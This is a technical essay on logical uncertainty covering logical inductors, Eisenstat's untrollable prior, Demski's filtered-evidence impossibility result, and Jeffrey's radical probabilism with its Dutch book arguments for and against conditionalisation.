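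Bayes' rule governs only part of this process. On day 100, the reasoner responds to a theorem by conditioning P₁₀₀ on it. But the algorithm calculates P₁₀₁ afresh from the traders' new orders, without conditioning P₁₀₀ and without any new observation. If the reasoner kept using one day's distribution, that distribution would be a fixed computable prior, and a troll could manipulate it as long as it gave every theorem positive probability.

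### The wrong kind of uncertainty

Garrabrant's updateless agent in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* has two parts. One prints logical facts. The other, without using those facts, chooses a policy that specifies what to do for each possible printout. It chooses the one with the highest expected utility under the universal inductor, and the agent then applies it to the actual printout.

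The plan fails because the inductor is uncertain about whether its bits describe PA, set theory or something else, while the agent needs to be uncertain about the results of computations, such as remote digits of pi. An advanced universal inductor already predicts those results. For the same reason, Garrabrant came to think that early work on probabilities over complete theories had mostly been a distraction. A commenter defended that work as a useful analogy, arguing that asking what an uncomputable oracle will output resembles asking what a very long computation will output.

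Appel's *Doubts about Updatelessness* examines the consequences for counterfactual mugging with a remote binary digit of pi. Paying costs $1 if the digit is 0, and being willing to pay earns $2 if it is 1. Suppose the agent uses the limit of a universal inductor, conditioned on a long run of earlier digits, so that it is almost certain of the true digit. The agent then adopts a policy of paying if the digit is 1, because the policy is worth about $2, but refuses if the digit is 0, because the policy is worth about −$1.

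This outcome depends on how the predictor works out what the agent would do if the digit were different. To do this properly, the predictor would have to change the agent's own calculations, but traders compute the digits of pi in too many ways. They use standard formulas, random simulation or encrypted programs, and some check their own work for tampering. Appel argued that consistently falsifying one digit would require falsifying all of mathematics. He concluded that such problems have more to do with influencing the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

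### Fixed beliefs fail the criterion

The limiting prices P∞ are coherent, but they cannot serve as the prior that universal inductors lack. No program can compute P∞, so it is not a market in the usual sense. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (Appel, 2018) proves that an efficient trader would exploit P∞ even if something could supply its prices.

If a market offers the same prices every day, they must at least be coherent, or a trader could repeat the same profitable trade forever. Sentences such as "the bits begin with 0", "the bits begin with 1" and "the bits begin with 00" each specify a prefix. There are 2ᵐ such sentences for prefixes of length m, and exactly one of them is true, so their prices sum to $1.

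The trader goes through these sentences one at a time. Each day it sells what it holds and buys $1 worth of the next sentence, or 2ⁿ shares on day n if that costs less. (The limit on shares avoids dividing by zero when the price is zero.) Since prices never change, it always gets its money back when it sells, so it can never be down more than $1. But if we start from the empty string and keep adding whichever bit makes the cheaper sentence, the price at length m is at most 1/2ᵐ. The trader's dollar then buys at least 2ᵐ shares, each worth $1 in the world where all of these sentences are true. In that world, it is up at least $1,023 at length 10. Its possible gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

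The same argument works over PA with undecidable sentences in place of bits. Appel first chose a series starting with "PA is consistent" and "PA plus that sentence is consistent", but a commenter noted that the second implies the first, so not every combination of truth values is possible. Sentences constructed by self-reference avoid this problem.

The trader never keeps its gains, because the day after it holds a thousand shares of a true sentence, it sells them all for the dollar it paid. It counts as exploiting the market only because the definition of exploitation values its holdings in each possible world on each day. An actual logical inductor can't be exploited this way because its prices move, so the trader can't count on recovering its dollar.

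Appel did not discuss what this means for Bayesians, and the following inference needs checking. A Bayesian who receives no new evidence keeps the same beliefs, so by this theorem she is not a logical inductor, however good those beliefs are. If a reasoner changes her probabilities only by conditioning on the theorems a deductive process prints, and the process prints nothing, her beliefs stay constant and a trader exploits them. So it seems that no such reasoner can meet the criterion for every deductive process. The criterion would then require beliefs to keep changing forever, even without new evidence.

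### Weaker criteria

This could be a fault in Bayesian reasoning or in the criterion. Appel suspected the criterion, which seemed to restrict how prices approach their limit more than it restricts the limit itself. Appel and Eisenstat distinguished two demands in it. The first is that traders must not be able to make a sure profit, and the second is that the market must not price anything so low that a buyer could make unlimited gains in some possible world. Appel thought the second demand was too strict and offered two ways to relax it.

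One proposal counts a trader as exploiting the market only if the worlds in which it makes unlimited gains have positive probability under some suitable measure. The lowest-priced path in the proof leads to a single world whose true sentences no program can list. Garrabrant and colleagues had shown that if a program could list them, their joint limiting price would stay above some positive number. But this proposal alone does not protect every constant distribution from exploitation. The trader works through all the sentences of each length, so in every world it holds the true one at some point. If the bits are priced as fair coin tosses, its paper gains are unlimited in every world.

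The other proposal requires the trader's net worth to approach infinity, not just reach high values occasionally. The trader in the proof fails this test because it is down a dollar on most days. But the commenter sketched another trader that passes. It looks for a series of sentences where, for each n, the claim that the first n are all true is priced at no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars, and it spends 1/2ⁿ dollars on each of these claims. That costs at most $1 in total and buys at least one share every time, so if all the sentences are true, its holdings grow forever. If a claim turns out to be too expensive, the trader sells it and the later ones at the price it paid and picks a different sentence. The commenter left out the details needed to make these trades continuous.

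Together, the two changes allow coherent constant prices, at least if the measure is the one given by the prices themselves. A trader's average net worth over all worlds, weighted by those prices, is always zero because every trade is fair at the market's own odds. If the trader's losses also never exceed some fixed amount, its net worth cannot approach infinity in a set of worlds with positive probability.

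Demski later called Appel's theorem puzzling but far from damning. He reported unpublished work, mostly Eisenstat's, on a weaker criterion that allows constant distributions. As he remembered the result, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. The weaker criterion therefore admits new price lists only if someone has tailored them to one deductive process in advance, which Demski described as replacing induction with foreknowledge. He allowed that this result might need further technical assumptions, and he had not written it up when a reader asked again. If he remembered correctly, a Bayesian whose probabilities stay fixed when she receives no new information would fail even the weaker criterion for some deductive process.

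### Eisenstat's prior

Eisenstat's approach, set out in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, does not use a market and starts from Demski's random theories. Let μ be a probability distribution that gives every sentence a positive weight. As in Demski's prior, we draw sentences from μ forever, and the probability of A is the chance that A appears in the resulting sequence. Unlike in Demski's prior, we reject a sentence only if the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone show that it contradicts the earlier ones.

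Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which facts are announced to the reasoner. When a theorem prover prints S as its nth theorem, the reasoner conditions on "the nth announcement is S" rather than just on S. This is easy because each draw depends only on the earlier ones, so the reasoner can fix the announcements made so far and work out how the random drawing would continue.

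A program can calculate all of these probabilities to any desired accuracy, which is not true of Demski's original prior. Whatever has been announced, the next draw has at least some fixed probability of settling A, so the program can work out in advance how many draws make it almost certain that A or its negation has appeared.

The following example compares the two kinds of evidence. Suppose nearly all of μ's weight lies on A, "not A", T and "not T", about a quarter on each. A and T then each have a probability of about 1/2 and are independent. If the reasoner conditions on "A implies T" as a bare fact, the probability of A falls to 1/3, as in the earlier example of trolling. Suppose she conditions instead on "the first announcement is 'A implies T'". These are the possibilities for the next draw:

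| Next draw | Chance | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1 |
| not A | 1/4 | 0 |
| T | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| not T | 1/4 | 0 |

The total is 1/4 + 1/8, so the probability of A falls only to 3/8. The implication lowers A's probability only because "not T" might come up before A does.

### Why a troll cannot move it without limit

As long as the announcements have not settled A, the next draw may be A itself, and this happens with probability at least μ(A). Rejecting inconsistent sentences can only raise that chance. A therefore always has a probability of at least μ(A). By the same reasoning, "not A" has a probability of at least μ(not A), so

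μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(not A).

The troll can keep proving "A implies T₁", "A implies T₂" and so on indefinitely. Each implication adds another sentence, such as "not T₁" or "not T₂", that would make A false. But the weights of all these sentences add up to less than 1, so their total can never exceed a fixed multiple of the chance of drawing A.

Eisenstat's prior is still computable, respects "and", "or" and "not", and gives every theorem nonzero probability, so the trolling theorem would apply to a reasoner who conditioned it on bare theorems. The trolling theorem doesn't apply to conditioning on announcements, because it assumes that the evidence consists of theorems. Although "A implies T" is a theorem of PA, "the fifth announcement is 'A implies T'" is a claim about the world that PA doesn't prove. Learning it rules out cases in which A is false as well as cases in which A is true, since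 in both kinds the fifth announcement might have been something else.

The probabilities also converge. A reader of Demski's post gave a simple version of the main step. Suppose μ(A) is 0.01, and choose a finite set F that contains A and carries more than 0.9995 of μ's total weight, so that everything outside F weighs less than 0.0005. If we keep drawing sentences from μ, the chance of getting A before anything outside F is more than 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0005), or about 95%. Sentences drawn from F before A may already have ruled it out, but that also decides A, so sentences in F decide A with a probability of at least 95%.

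New announcements affect those sentences only by ruling out combinations of truth values for them. F is finite, so there are finitely many combinations, and after some day the announcements rule out no more. From then on, the probability of A can change only through the remaining 5%. We can make that remainder as small as we like by choosing a larger F, so the probability converges. The limit depends on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If these include every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with PA.

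### What the prior gives up

The bounds protect only a few sentences well. Since the weights in μ sum to 1, no more than 100 sentences can have a weight above 1%. If A and its negation each have a weight of one billionth, the bounds allow A's probability to swing between almost 0 and almost 1. Convergence ensures that these swings eventually die out, but there is no bound on how long that takes. A commenter also found it unnatural that the prior protects a few sentences in a family, such as the instances of a single general claim, so much better than the rest.

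The prior also learns very little from experience. Suppose the theorem prover proves that a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on each input from 1 to 1,000. If μ treats a sentence and its negation alike, the same claim about input 1,001 still has a probability of about one half, because propositional logic does not connect the cases. A logical inductor would come to assign a high probability to the pattern continuing. Eisenstat's prior does not satisfy this or most of the other learning theorems, and Demski continued to regard logical induction as the gold standard. He hoped that other simple ways of sampling sentences would recover more of its properties.

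The prior also models the world's announcements crudely. It always treats the next announcement as a fresh draw from μ. A reasoner who had seen someone reveal only blue blocks from a mixed collection would expect more blue ones, but this prior makes no such adjustment. It also assigns probability 1 to the world eventually announcing either A or "not A" for every sentence A, although a prover that prints only theorems of PA will never print either one if A is undecidable in PA.

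Finally, the reasoner must recognise every contradiction that truth tables can reveal. For a formula with 100 independent parts, the truth table has 2¹⁰⁰ lines, or about 10³⁰. Someone who has not checked them all can reasonably be unsure whether the formula is always true, but if it is, Eisenstat's prior gives it probability 1 from the start. Appel objected that this kind of doubt plainly exists.

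### A pool of constraints

Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, which followed within days, tries to make the prior learn. One version in Demski's earlier work draws programs instead of single sentences, and each program may print an endless list of sentences. This gives positive probability to all the axioms of PA together. But a program could print a sentence A arbitrarily late, so there is no way to know how long to wait for a good estimate of A's probability.

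Appel uses programs that check sentences instead of printing them. Each checker reads a finite series of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit that depends on the length of the series. One checker might enforce propositional consistency. Another might express trust in some other machine by rejecting any series that contains both "the machine outputs B" and "not B". The process keeps a pool of checkers and repeats four steps:

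1. Draw a checker at random and add it to the pool if it runs in time and accepts all the sentences so far.
2. Draw a sentence S and test every checker in the pool on adding S and on adding "not S". Remove any that run out of time or reject both.
3. Compare the total weight of the checkers that accept only S with that of the checkers that accept only "not S". Add S or "not S" to the series with probabilities in proportion to these weights.
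4. Remove the checkers on the losing side.

If the checkers that accept only S have a total weight of 0.3 and those that accept only "not S" have a total weight of 0.1, S joins the series with probability 3/4. A large pool will usually contain some checkers that fit the whole past but disagree about the next theorem. Appel first considered choosing between the two sides with a fair coin, but that would get half of those questions wrong forever.

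Appel argues, though without a full proof, that the weights solve this problem. If the world announces theorems that follow certain rules, checkers that express those rules are never wrong, so their weight stays the same. A mistaken checker drops out the first time it is wrong about a theorem. The weights of all the mistaken checkers have a finite sum, so the weight of those about to make their first mistake must shrink towards zero. The correct checkers therefore come to dominate the predictions.

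Under the heading "Handwaving", Appel lists properties that the prior ought to have:

- A program can approximate its probabilities in a known time.
- The reasoner can condition on sentences or on constraints.
- In the limit, it learns every constraint that holds of the theorems and is quick enough to check.
- It becomes coherent without checking full propositional consistency at every step.

The last claim has a problem. Appel's lower-compute checker rejects a series only if it contains some sentences, the statement that together they imply "not B", and B itself. Suppose the series contains C, D, "C implies not B" and "D implies B". The checker rejects B because of C and "not B" because of D, so the process discards the series. As a result, the prior gives a probability close to 1 that a constraint which has held for every theorem so far will eventually fail.

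Appel considered letting the process stop when it gets stuck like this, then rescaling the probabilities of B and "not B" so that they sum to 1. According to a later note, with a proof still to come, a program could still approximate the result in a known time, though with very loose bounds. Appel also saw a conflict that this change does not resolve. The method guarantees that S or "not S" will turn up by a known time, but a reasoner predicting a real theorem prover should often expect neither to appear for an astronomically long time.

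### Filtered evidence

When someone has selected the evidence, the standard Bayesian advice is to condition on being told a fact, not just on the fact. Eisenstat's prior follows this advice. A better version would also learn how the speaker chooses what to announce. In March 2020, Demski published a result showing that this is impossible in general, even if the speaker's next remark is easy to predict.

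He considers a listener who hears a series of claims and who meets these requirements:

- A program can compute her probabilities.
- She never gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that sum to more than 1.
- She trusts the speaker, so that given "the speaker claims X at time t", she is certain of X.
- She gives some positive probability to the possibility that the speaker is reciting the theorems of PA in the order in which some simple program prints them.

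Demski states the last requirement more broadly, for all the lists that a program could produce, but the proof needs only this case. The requirements cannot all be met at once, although each is reasonable alone and none requires the listener to know any theorem in advance.

Suppose the listener gives the whole recital a prior probability of one in a million, and the speaker really is reciting theorems in this order. Her prior probability for the first n remarks falls toward one in a million as n grows, because in the end only the full recital fits everything she has heard. Once it has fallen to 1.5 in a million, the probability of the full recital, given what she has heard, is 1/1.5, or two thirds.

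She now assigns a probability of two thirds to the speaker eventually claiming every theorem of PA, each at a particular time. Since she trusts the speaker, she must give each theorem a probability of at least two thirds. By the second requirement, every refutable sentence then has a probability of at most one third. A program could therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences by computing her probabilities, but no program can separate them.

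*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) shows that the separation is impossible even for a program that can abstain on all other sentences. It also points out that the obstacle doesn't arise for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can decide every question. Demski's proof would fail for a speaker who recited only theorems of such a theory.

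The difficulty therefore remains even when the speaker is simple enough for the listener to understand. She may have a perfect model of the speaker among her hypotheses and predict the next thousand remarks correctly, but still be unable to work out everything those remarks will eventually commit her to. One summary in the discussion of the result was that updating perfectly on a claim would require her to know why the speaker made it, which in the worst case means knowing everything the speaker will ever say.

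A listener who models why she is told things must give up one of the four requirements. Eisenstat's prior meets the first three, so it must fail the last. However long theorems have been announced in a perfectly regular order, the prior treats the next announcement as a random draw. It therefore gives zero probability to the regular order continuing forever, since that probability is a product of infinitely many small factors. A cleverer version of the same idea could not completely correct the crude model of announcements, because it too would have to give up one of the requirements.

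A logical inductor avoids the contradiction because its confidence in theorems grows day by day. On any day it needs to be confident only of the theorems whose patterns it has already learned, whereas Demski's listener eventually needs a single set of computable beliefs that is confident of all theorems at once.

### Later constructions

Since then, nobody appears to have published a computable prior that changes only by conditioning and learns as much as a logical inductor does. Two later works take different approaches to the problem.

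In *On Learning to Prove*, Huang (2019) assigns probabilities to descriptions of possible worlds devised by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Each description lists which kinds of individual exist, up to a fixed depth of nested quantifiers such as "for every" and "there is". No two descriptions can both be true, so a reasoner can update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. The reasoner may give some probability to a description without knowing that it is inconsistent, and may give two logically equivalent sentences different probabilities until she discovers that they are equivalent. Huang calls the reasoner's beliefs reasonable if she never gives zero probability to a description she has not yet refuted. He proposes training a theorem prover through a game in which players take turns judging which descriptions are consistent.

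There are far too many descriptions for practical use. Suppose a language has one relation, "x is less than y", and descriptions consider at most two individuals at a time. The first individual either is or isn't less than itself, which gives two kinds. A second individual adds three yes-or-no facts, which give eight kinds. Each kind of first individual may exist alongside any of the 2⁸ selections of these eight, so there are 2 × 256 = 512 full kinds. A world may contain any selection of those, which makes 2⁵¹² descriptions, or more than 10¹⁵⁴. The number grows faster than exponentially with each further level of quantifiers. Huang suggests saving space by treating some descriptions as indistinguishable, though the method could then no longer prove everything, and did not implement the game.

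The other approach keeps the prior coherent with PA and gives up computability. Mercier and colleagues constructed Δ₂ priors of this kind in 2026. A program can approximate the probabilities these priors assign in the limit, and therefore also the conditional probabilities, which are ratios of them, but its output never shows how close the approximations are. Mercier and colleagues conclude that such a prior is as useless to finite reasoners as one that no formula can define. Eisenstat's prior is less limited, because a program can calculate its probabilities on any given day as accurately as required, though it can't do the same for the values they converge to.

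## Whether rational belief change has to be Bayesian

Each attempt to restore conditionalisation has given up something valuable, such as computability or most of the ability to learn from experience. In 2020, Demski argued that rationality never required conditionalisation. He took the argument from Richard Jeffrey, a Princeton philosopher who called his view radical probabilism, and treated logical induction as a worked-out version of that view. Jeffrey wanted a theory of belief with fewer assumptions, and Demski finds it remarkable that he got so far without the problem of logical uncertainty to motivate him.

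### The assumptions behind conditioning

Demski breaks the orthodox view, which Jeffrey called dogmatic probabilism, into five assumptions:

- Change over time: a rational person has a series of belief states, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on.
- Coherence: each of these obeys the laws of probability.
- Empiricism: she changes her beliefs only because she has observed that some proposition is true.
- Certainty: she gives probability 1 to whatever she has observed.
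- Rigidity: observing A leaves every probability conditional on A as it was.

Suppose she observes A on day n. By certainty, Pₙ₊₁(A) = 1, so for any sentence B, Pₙ₊₁(B) equals Pₙ₊₁(B | A). By rigidity, Pₙ₊₁(B | A) equals Pₙ(B | A). Therefore

Pₙ₊₁(B) = Pₙ(B | A),

which is conditionalisation. Empiricism adds that she never changes her mind in any other way.

Jeffrey kept the first two assumptions and dropped empiricism, certainty and rigidity. People may still become certain of an observation and condition on it, but he saw no reason they must.

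### Cloth by candlelight

The philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis held that every uncertain belief must rest on evidence that is certain. Jeffrey replied that it can be "probabilities all the way down, to the roots", a remark Huttegger (2017) uses as an epigraph in *Radical Probabilism*.

In Jeffrey's best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems green, but it could be blue or, less plausibly, violet. Suppose she also has opinions about whether the shop will sell the cloth tomorrow, which depend on its colour:

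| Colour | Probability before looking | Probability after looking | Probability of a sale, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Before looking, she gives a sale a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.56. Jeffrey's rule keeps the last column fixed and uses the new colour probabilities, which gives 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.42. With only two possibilities, A and not A, and a new probability c for A, the rule is

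Pₙ₊₁(B) = c × Pₙ(B | A) + (1 − c) × Pₙ(B | not A).

If c is 1, this is ordinary conditioning.

An orthodox Bayesian will insist that she must have observed something for certain. In an imaginary dialogue by Demski, Jeffrey asks what it was. She can't be certain that the cloth is green, or even that she was looking at cloth. Nor does she know in detail what light reached her eyes, because the retina sharpens contrast and colour before signalling the brain, the optic nerve adds noise, and the visual cortex processes the result again. She can be certain that she had some experience, but conditioning on that would not make her 70% confident that the cloth is green.

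Jeffrey's rule still assumes rigidity, which can fail even in this example. If the candle also shows a sheen that suggests silk, and silk sells well, then her probability of a sale given that the cloth is green should rise too. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, works out when a bookmaker can enforce the rule. In his example, q has a probability of 0.9 if p is true and 0.2 if p is false. Tomorrow a person will get uncertain news about p, and the day after she will learn whether p is true. If she learns nothing else relevant by then, she will end up giving q a probability of 0.9 or 0.2. Suppose that tomorrow she gives p a probability of 0.6. To avoid a sure loss, she must then give q a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62, as Jeffrey's rule says. If she might learn something else relevant, the argument fails, and it fails for conditioning too, even if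 she becomes certain of p.

Demski cares most about changes in belief that break rigidity. Someone might decide now that if a flying saucer landed in her garden, she would conclude that she was hallucinating. She probably has no such plan for a convincing proof that P = NP, the conjecture that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. She would have to think about what to conclude. Demski calls such unplanned changes fluid, and he sees them mainly as the result of having had longer to think.

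### Virtual evidence

Jeffrey's rule can give different results depending on the order of two observations. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 30% to rain last night in both of two neighbouring towns, Ashby and Barton, 30% to rain in neither, and 20% to rain in each town alone. A damp patch of road makes her 60% confident that it rained in Barton. Because she thinks rain in one town makes rain in the other more likely, her probability of rain in Ashby also rises, from 50% to 52%. Then a similar patch makes her 60% confident that it rained in Ashby, which raises her probability for Barton to about 61.5%. If she had seen the patches in the opposite order, she would have ended with about 61.5% for Ashby and 60% for Barton.

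The difficulty is that a target such as 60% combines the new evidence with what she already believed. Jeffrey came to prefer a method that keeps them apart, called virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl also recommended. Virtual evidence consists only of a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one possibility over another. A patch that takes Barton from 50% to 60% favours rain there by 3 to 2. She multiplies the probability of each case with rain in Barton by 3 and each case without it by 2, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If she treats the two patches as independent evidence and does the same for Ashby, both towns end at about 61.9%, whichever she updates first.

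The method is useful for combining the opinions of experts whose reasons one can't follow. Demski imagines friends judging whether an old artefact came from humans or aliens. A metallurgist says her test results favour a human origin by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist says the style favours aliens by 2 to 1. If their evidence is independent, together it favours humans by 2 to 1. Someone who started with odds of 3 to 1 for humans should now be at 6 to 1.

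The glimpse of the cloth by candlelight amounts to virtual evidence of 56 : 20 : 3 for green, blue and violet. We can turn it into ordinary conditioning by adding a new proposition E and stipulating that E has a probability of 0.56 if the cloth is green, 0.20 if it is blue and 0.03 if it is violet. The total probability of E is then 0.24, and conditioning on E gives green a probability of 0.168/0.24 = 0.7, blue 0.25 and violet 0.05.

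The same construction works for any change of belief that doesn't raise a probability from zero, which no multiplication can do. With finitely many possibilities, we can make them specific enough that each one settles every question the person has an opinion about. Dividing the new probability of each possibility by the old one gives the virtual evidence that leads from the old beliefs to the new ones. Skyrms makes the equivalent point that Jeffrey's rule describes every such change when it is applied to these most specific possibilities.

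Demski therefore says that every update is a Bayesian update, given the right virtual evidence. But in this construction we calculate the likelihoods from the new beliefs, so a person who is still deciding what to believe can't use them. Unless she has another source for the likelihood ratios, Bayes' rule describes her change of belief without helping her make it.

### What a bookmaker can still enforce

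David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for conditioning, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973. It is diachronic, meaning that the bookmaker places bets at more than one time. Suppose a woman gives E a probability of 0.5 and H a probability of 0.6 conditional on E, but plans to lower H to 0.4 if she learns E. The bookmaker sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if H is true, with a refund if E is false. He also sells her a ticket for 10 cents that pays 20 cents if E is true. She considers both prices fair. If she learns E, he buys back the first ticket at her new price of 40 cents. She loses 10 cents whether or not E is true.

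| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H | −20 cents | 0 |
| Ticket on E | +10 cents | −10 cents |
| Total | −10 cents | −10 cents |

She loses 10 cents either way. Critics objected that a sensible person would foresee the loss and decline the first bet. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replied that the argument holds even under a stricter standard that lets her plan ahead.

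Jeffrey raises a different objection, which is that the bookmaker must know her plan. If she were going to raise her probability for H to 0.8, he would have to buy the first ticket from her at the start, and if he can't tell which way she will move, he can't guarantee a profit. The argument shows that anyone who fixes a rule in advance for responding to E should choose conditioning. It doesn't show that she must fix a rule, and it assumes that she will become certain of E.

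Even without a plan, she has to meet a weaker requirement, which a Bayesian also meets. Her present probability for X must equal her expected future probability, which is the average of the probabilities she might later give X, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she gives X a probability of 70% today but expects, on average, to give it 55% tomorrow. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if X is true. He also pays her 55 cents for a contract that requires her to pay him tomorrow whatever she then thinks the ticket is worth. Tomorrow he uses that payment to buy back the ticket. He keeps 15 cents whatever she has come to believe, and he needed to know only her beliefs today.

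Skyrms derives the same requirement from the prices of two tickets. The first pays $1 if tomorrow's probability for p is a and p is true. The second pays $1 if tomorrow's probability for p is a, whether or not p is true. Tomorrow, either both tickets will be worthless, or the first will be worth a dollars and the second $1. Today's price for the first must therefore be a times the price of the second. This means that the agent's probability for p today, given that it will be a tomorrow, should be a. Averaging over all values of a gives the requirement.

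This leaves the woman in the Dutch book considerable freedom. Demski suggested that her credence may end up at 0.4 or 0.8 after she learns E, provided that she now expects it to average 0.6 in that case. He did not prove this as a general rule and thought it might need further conditions.

Skyrms's argument also partly vindicates the orthodox view. Once a person has probabilities for her own future probabilities, coherence requires her to change her beliefs by conditioning, but on propositions such as "tomorrow I will believe p to degree 0.4", which are very different from the sensory evidence C. I. Lewis had in mind.

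### Whether beliefs must settle down

Demski also claims that a rational person must eventually stop changing her mind back and forth, and that conditioning does not ensure that she will. His example is a Bayesian who is sure that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time and thinks the two equally likely, when in fact the coin is fair. Whenever she has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, she is back to 50% for each hypothesis, and the next toss takes one of them to two thirds. The counts are equal infinitely often, so her opinions never settle.

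Skyrms derives a convergence result from the requirement about expected future beliefs. A series of coherent beliefs about p is a martingale, a random sequence in which the expected next value always equals the present one. By a standard theorem, a martingale whose values stay between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. The usual proof assumes countable additivity, which means that for an infinite list of claims, no two of which can be true together, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti rejected that assumption. Skyrms reports that Sandy Zabell proved a version of the result in 2002 that doesn't need it and allows only finitely many bets at a time. Lopez-Wild defends countable additivity in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, arguing that a standard objection to any Dutch book argument for it confuses different senses of convergence.

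However, these theorems don't provide the guarantee Demski wants, because "with probability 1" means probability 1 according to the reasoner. The Bayesian with the coin satisfies the usual theorem. Both of her hypotheses give probability zero to a sequence in which half the tosses land heads, so she is certain that her opinions will converge, but they don't.

A logical inductor's prices converge whatever order the theorems arrive in, because of a trader that buys when a price is low and sells when it is high. That trader wouldn't count under the traditional rules for Dutch books, because its profit isn't certain. If the price never rises again, the trader is left holding a ticket that may be worthless. The logical induction criterion doesn't require a sure profit, so the trader counts. When a reader asked which bookmakers count, Demski agreed that his argument for convergence fails under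 the traditional rules. He pointed to Zabell's paper instead, though he had not yet studied its proofs.

Another critic asked how a generalisation of Bayesianism could guarantee more than Bayesianism does. Demski accepted that he had moved between several versions of the view and said that radical probabilism is only "mostly a generalization", meaning that it also makes some new demands. The convergence guarantee belongs to the version based on logical induction, which removes some restrictions on belief change but also adds one.

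### What logical induction adds to Jeffrey's view

Jeffrey allowed beliefs to change without evidence but did not explain where such changes should come from. Demski compares Jeffrey's account to a description of a drifting particle that omits the fluid around it. Logical induction supplies an explicit mechanism, since its prices respond to the orders of traders that have had longer to compute. It also specifies that the bookmakers a reasoner has to withstand are all the efficient traders.

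The two theories don't fully agree. Jeffrey assumed that beliefs obey the laws of probability exactly at every moment, and Skyrms assumed the same in deriving his convergence result. A logical inductor's prices obey those laws exactly only in the limit. They can also rise from zero, which even Jeffrey's most permissive kind of belief change rules out.

Skyrms's exact rule about tomorrow's beliefs also fails. One counterexample is the sentence "tomorrow's price for this sentence will be below 50 cents". Anyone told that tomorrow's price will be 40 cents should be certain that the sentence is true, but under the rule they would be 40% confident. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved only an approximate self-trust theorem.

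Logical induction is closer to the orthodox view than to Jeffrey's in that its evidence is beyond doubt. Its prices may take time to reflect a theorem, but its theorem prover never makes a mistake. Logical induction gives up empiricism and rigidity but keeps much of the certainty about observations that Jeffrey most wanted to remove.

### Conditioning on the message

Several readers defended the orthodox view by changing what the Bayesian conditions on. The Bayesian may be unsure what colour the cloth is, but she can be certain of a proposition such as "my visual system sent me message M". She then works out how likely that message would be given each colour, allowing for bad light and faulty eyes.

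One of them used Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. A neighbour telephones to say that the alarm has gone off. Pearl treats the call as virtual evidence about the alarm, but one can also condition on the call as an ordinary event. Suppose the probability of a call is 0.8 if the alarm went off and 0.2 if it did not. Conditioning on the call then gives the same probability of a burglary as virtual evidence of 4 to 1. The only difference is that conditioning requires the two probabilities and not just their ratio, though any pair with that ratio gives the same result. If the neighbour adds that she is 99% sure, the Bayesian can allow for her overconfidence instead of treating this as evidence of 99 to 1.

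Demski first replied that the prior then has to include a model of the eyes, the nerves and every other channel. This makes it even harder for a reasoner smaller than the world around her to include the truth among her hypotheses. His critic thought that one or two extra channels were a difference of degree, but accepted that a Bayesian can go badly wrong when all her hypotheses are false. Demski conceded that Jeffrey had never shown how to build a reasoner without some boundary at which signals become evidence.

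The critics seem to me to have the stronger argument about perception, because a camera's output is a definite string of bits and a designer loses little by treating it as certain.

Demski's stronger reply is that when a logical inductor sets new prices, it has no message whose likelihoods it could have looked up beforehand. More than one price list may balance the traders' orders, so the only event that would account for the change is "these are the new prices", and the inductor can't condition on that until it has finished calculating them. Skyrms's conditioning on tomorrow's probabilities has the same problem. It is always possible in principle, but it doesn't help calculate those probabilities.

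A related objection is that virtual evidence is already Bayesian, as its place in Pearl's textbook suggests. Demski answers that P(A | E), as textbooks usually define it, makes sense only if the reasoner already assigns a probability to E. Virtual evidence needs only a likelihood ratio, which may come from anywhere. A commenter pointed out that a rich enough set of events will contain a suitable E, and Demski agreed that one can always add it. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "Bayesian", which Demski applies to anyone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, whether or not they update by conditioning. But the orthodox claim was that a prior determines in advance how to respond to evidence, and adding an event afterwards to fit the response does not show that the prior determined it.

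### Which changes of mind to trust

If beliefs can rationally change without evidence, it is hard to say what is wrong with a pill that rearranges them at random. Demski answers that a radical probabilist trusts her future beliefs only when they result from a "virtuous epistemic process", meaning a way of thinking that she endorses, and the pill would interrupt that process.

A reader asked how this follows from the axioms. Demski replied that it doesn't, and that he had offered it as a sensible interpretation. Another critic objected that the theory lets each person decide what counts as a virtuous process, so it accommodates the distinction between thinking and taking the pill without explaining it. Zynda (2006), in *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, takes up a similar challenge, that Jeffrey can't call probabilities subjective and also call some judgements better than others. Zynda argues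 that Jeffrey can meet it. Coherence and the rule about expected future beliefs exclude some ways of thinking, but they allow many that disagree with one another.

The same critic doubted that Dutch books contribute anything. The critic argued that to decide which bookmakers are fair, one must already know what the reasoner could have worked out, and that is most of what a theory of rationality should explain. Demski replied that for logical induction, the criterion came first and the algorithm soon after. He added that without the criterion, the inductor's good properties would be an unconnected list.

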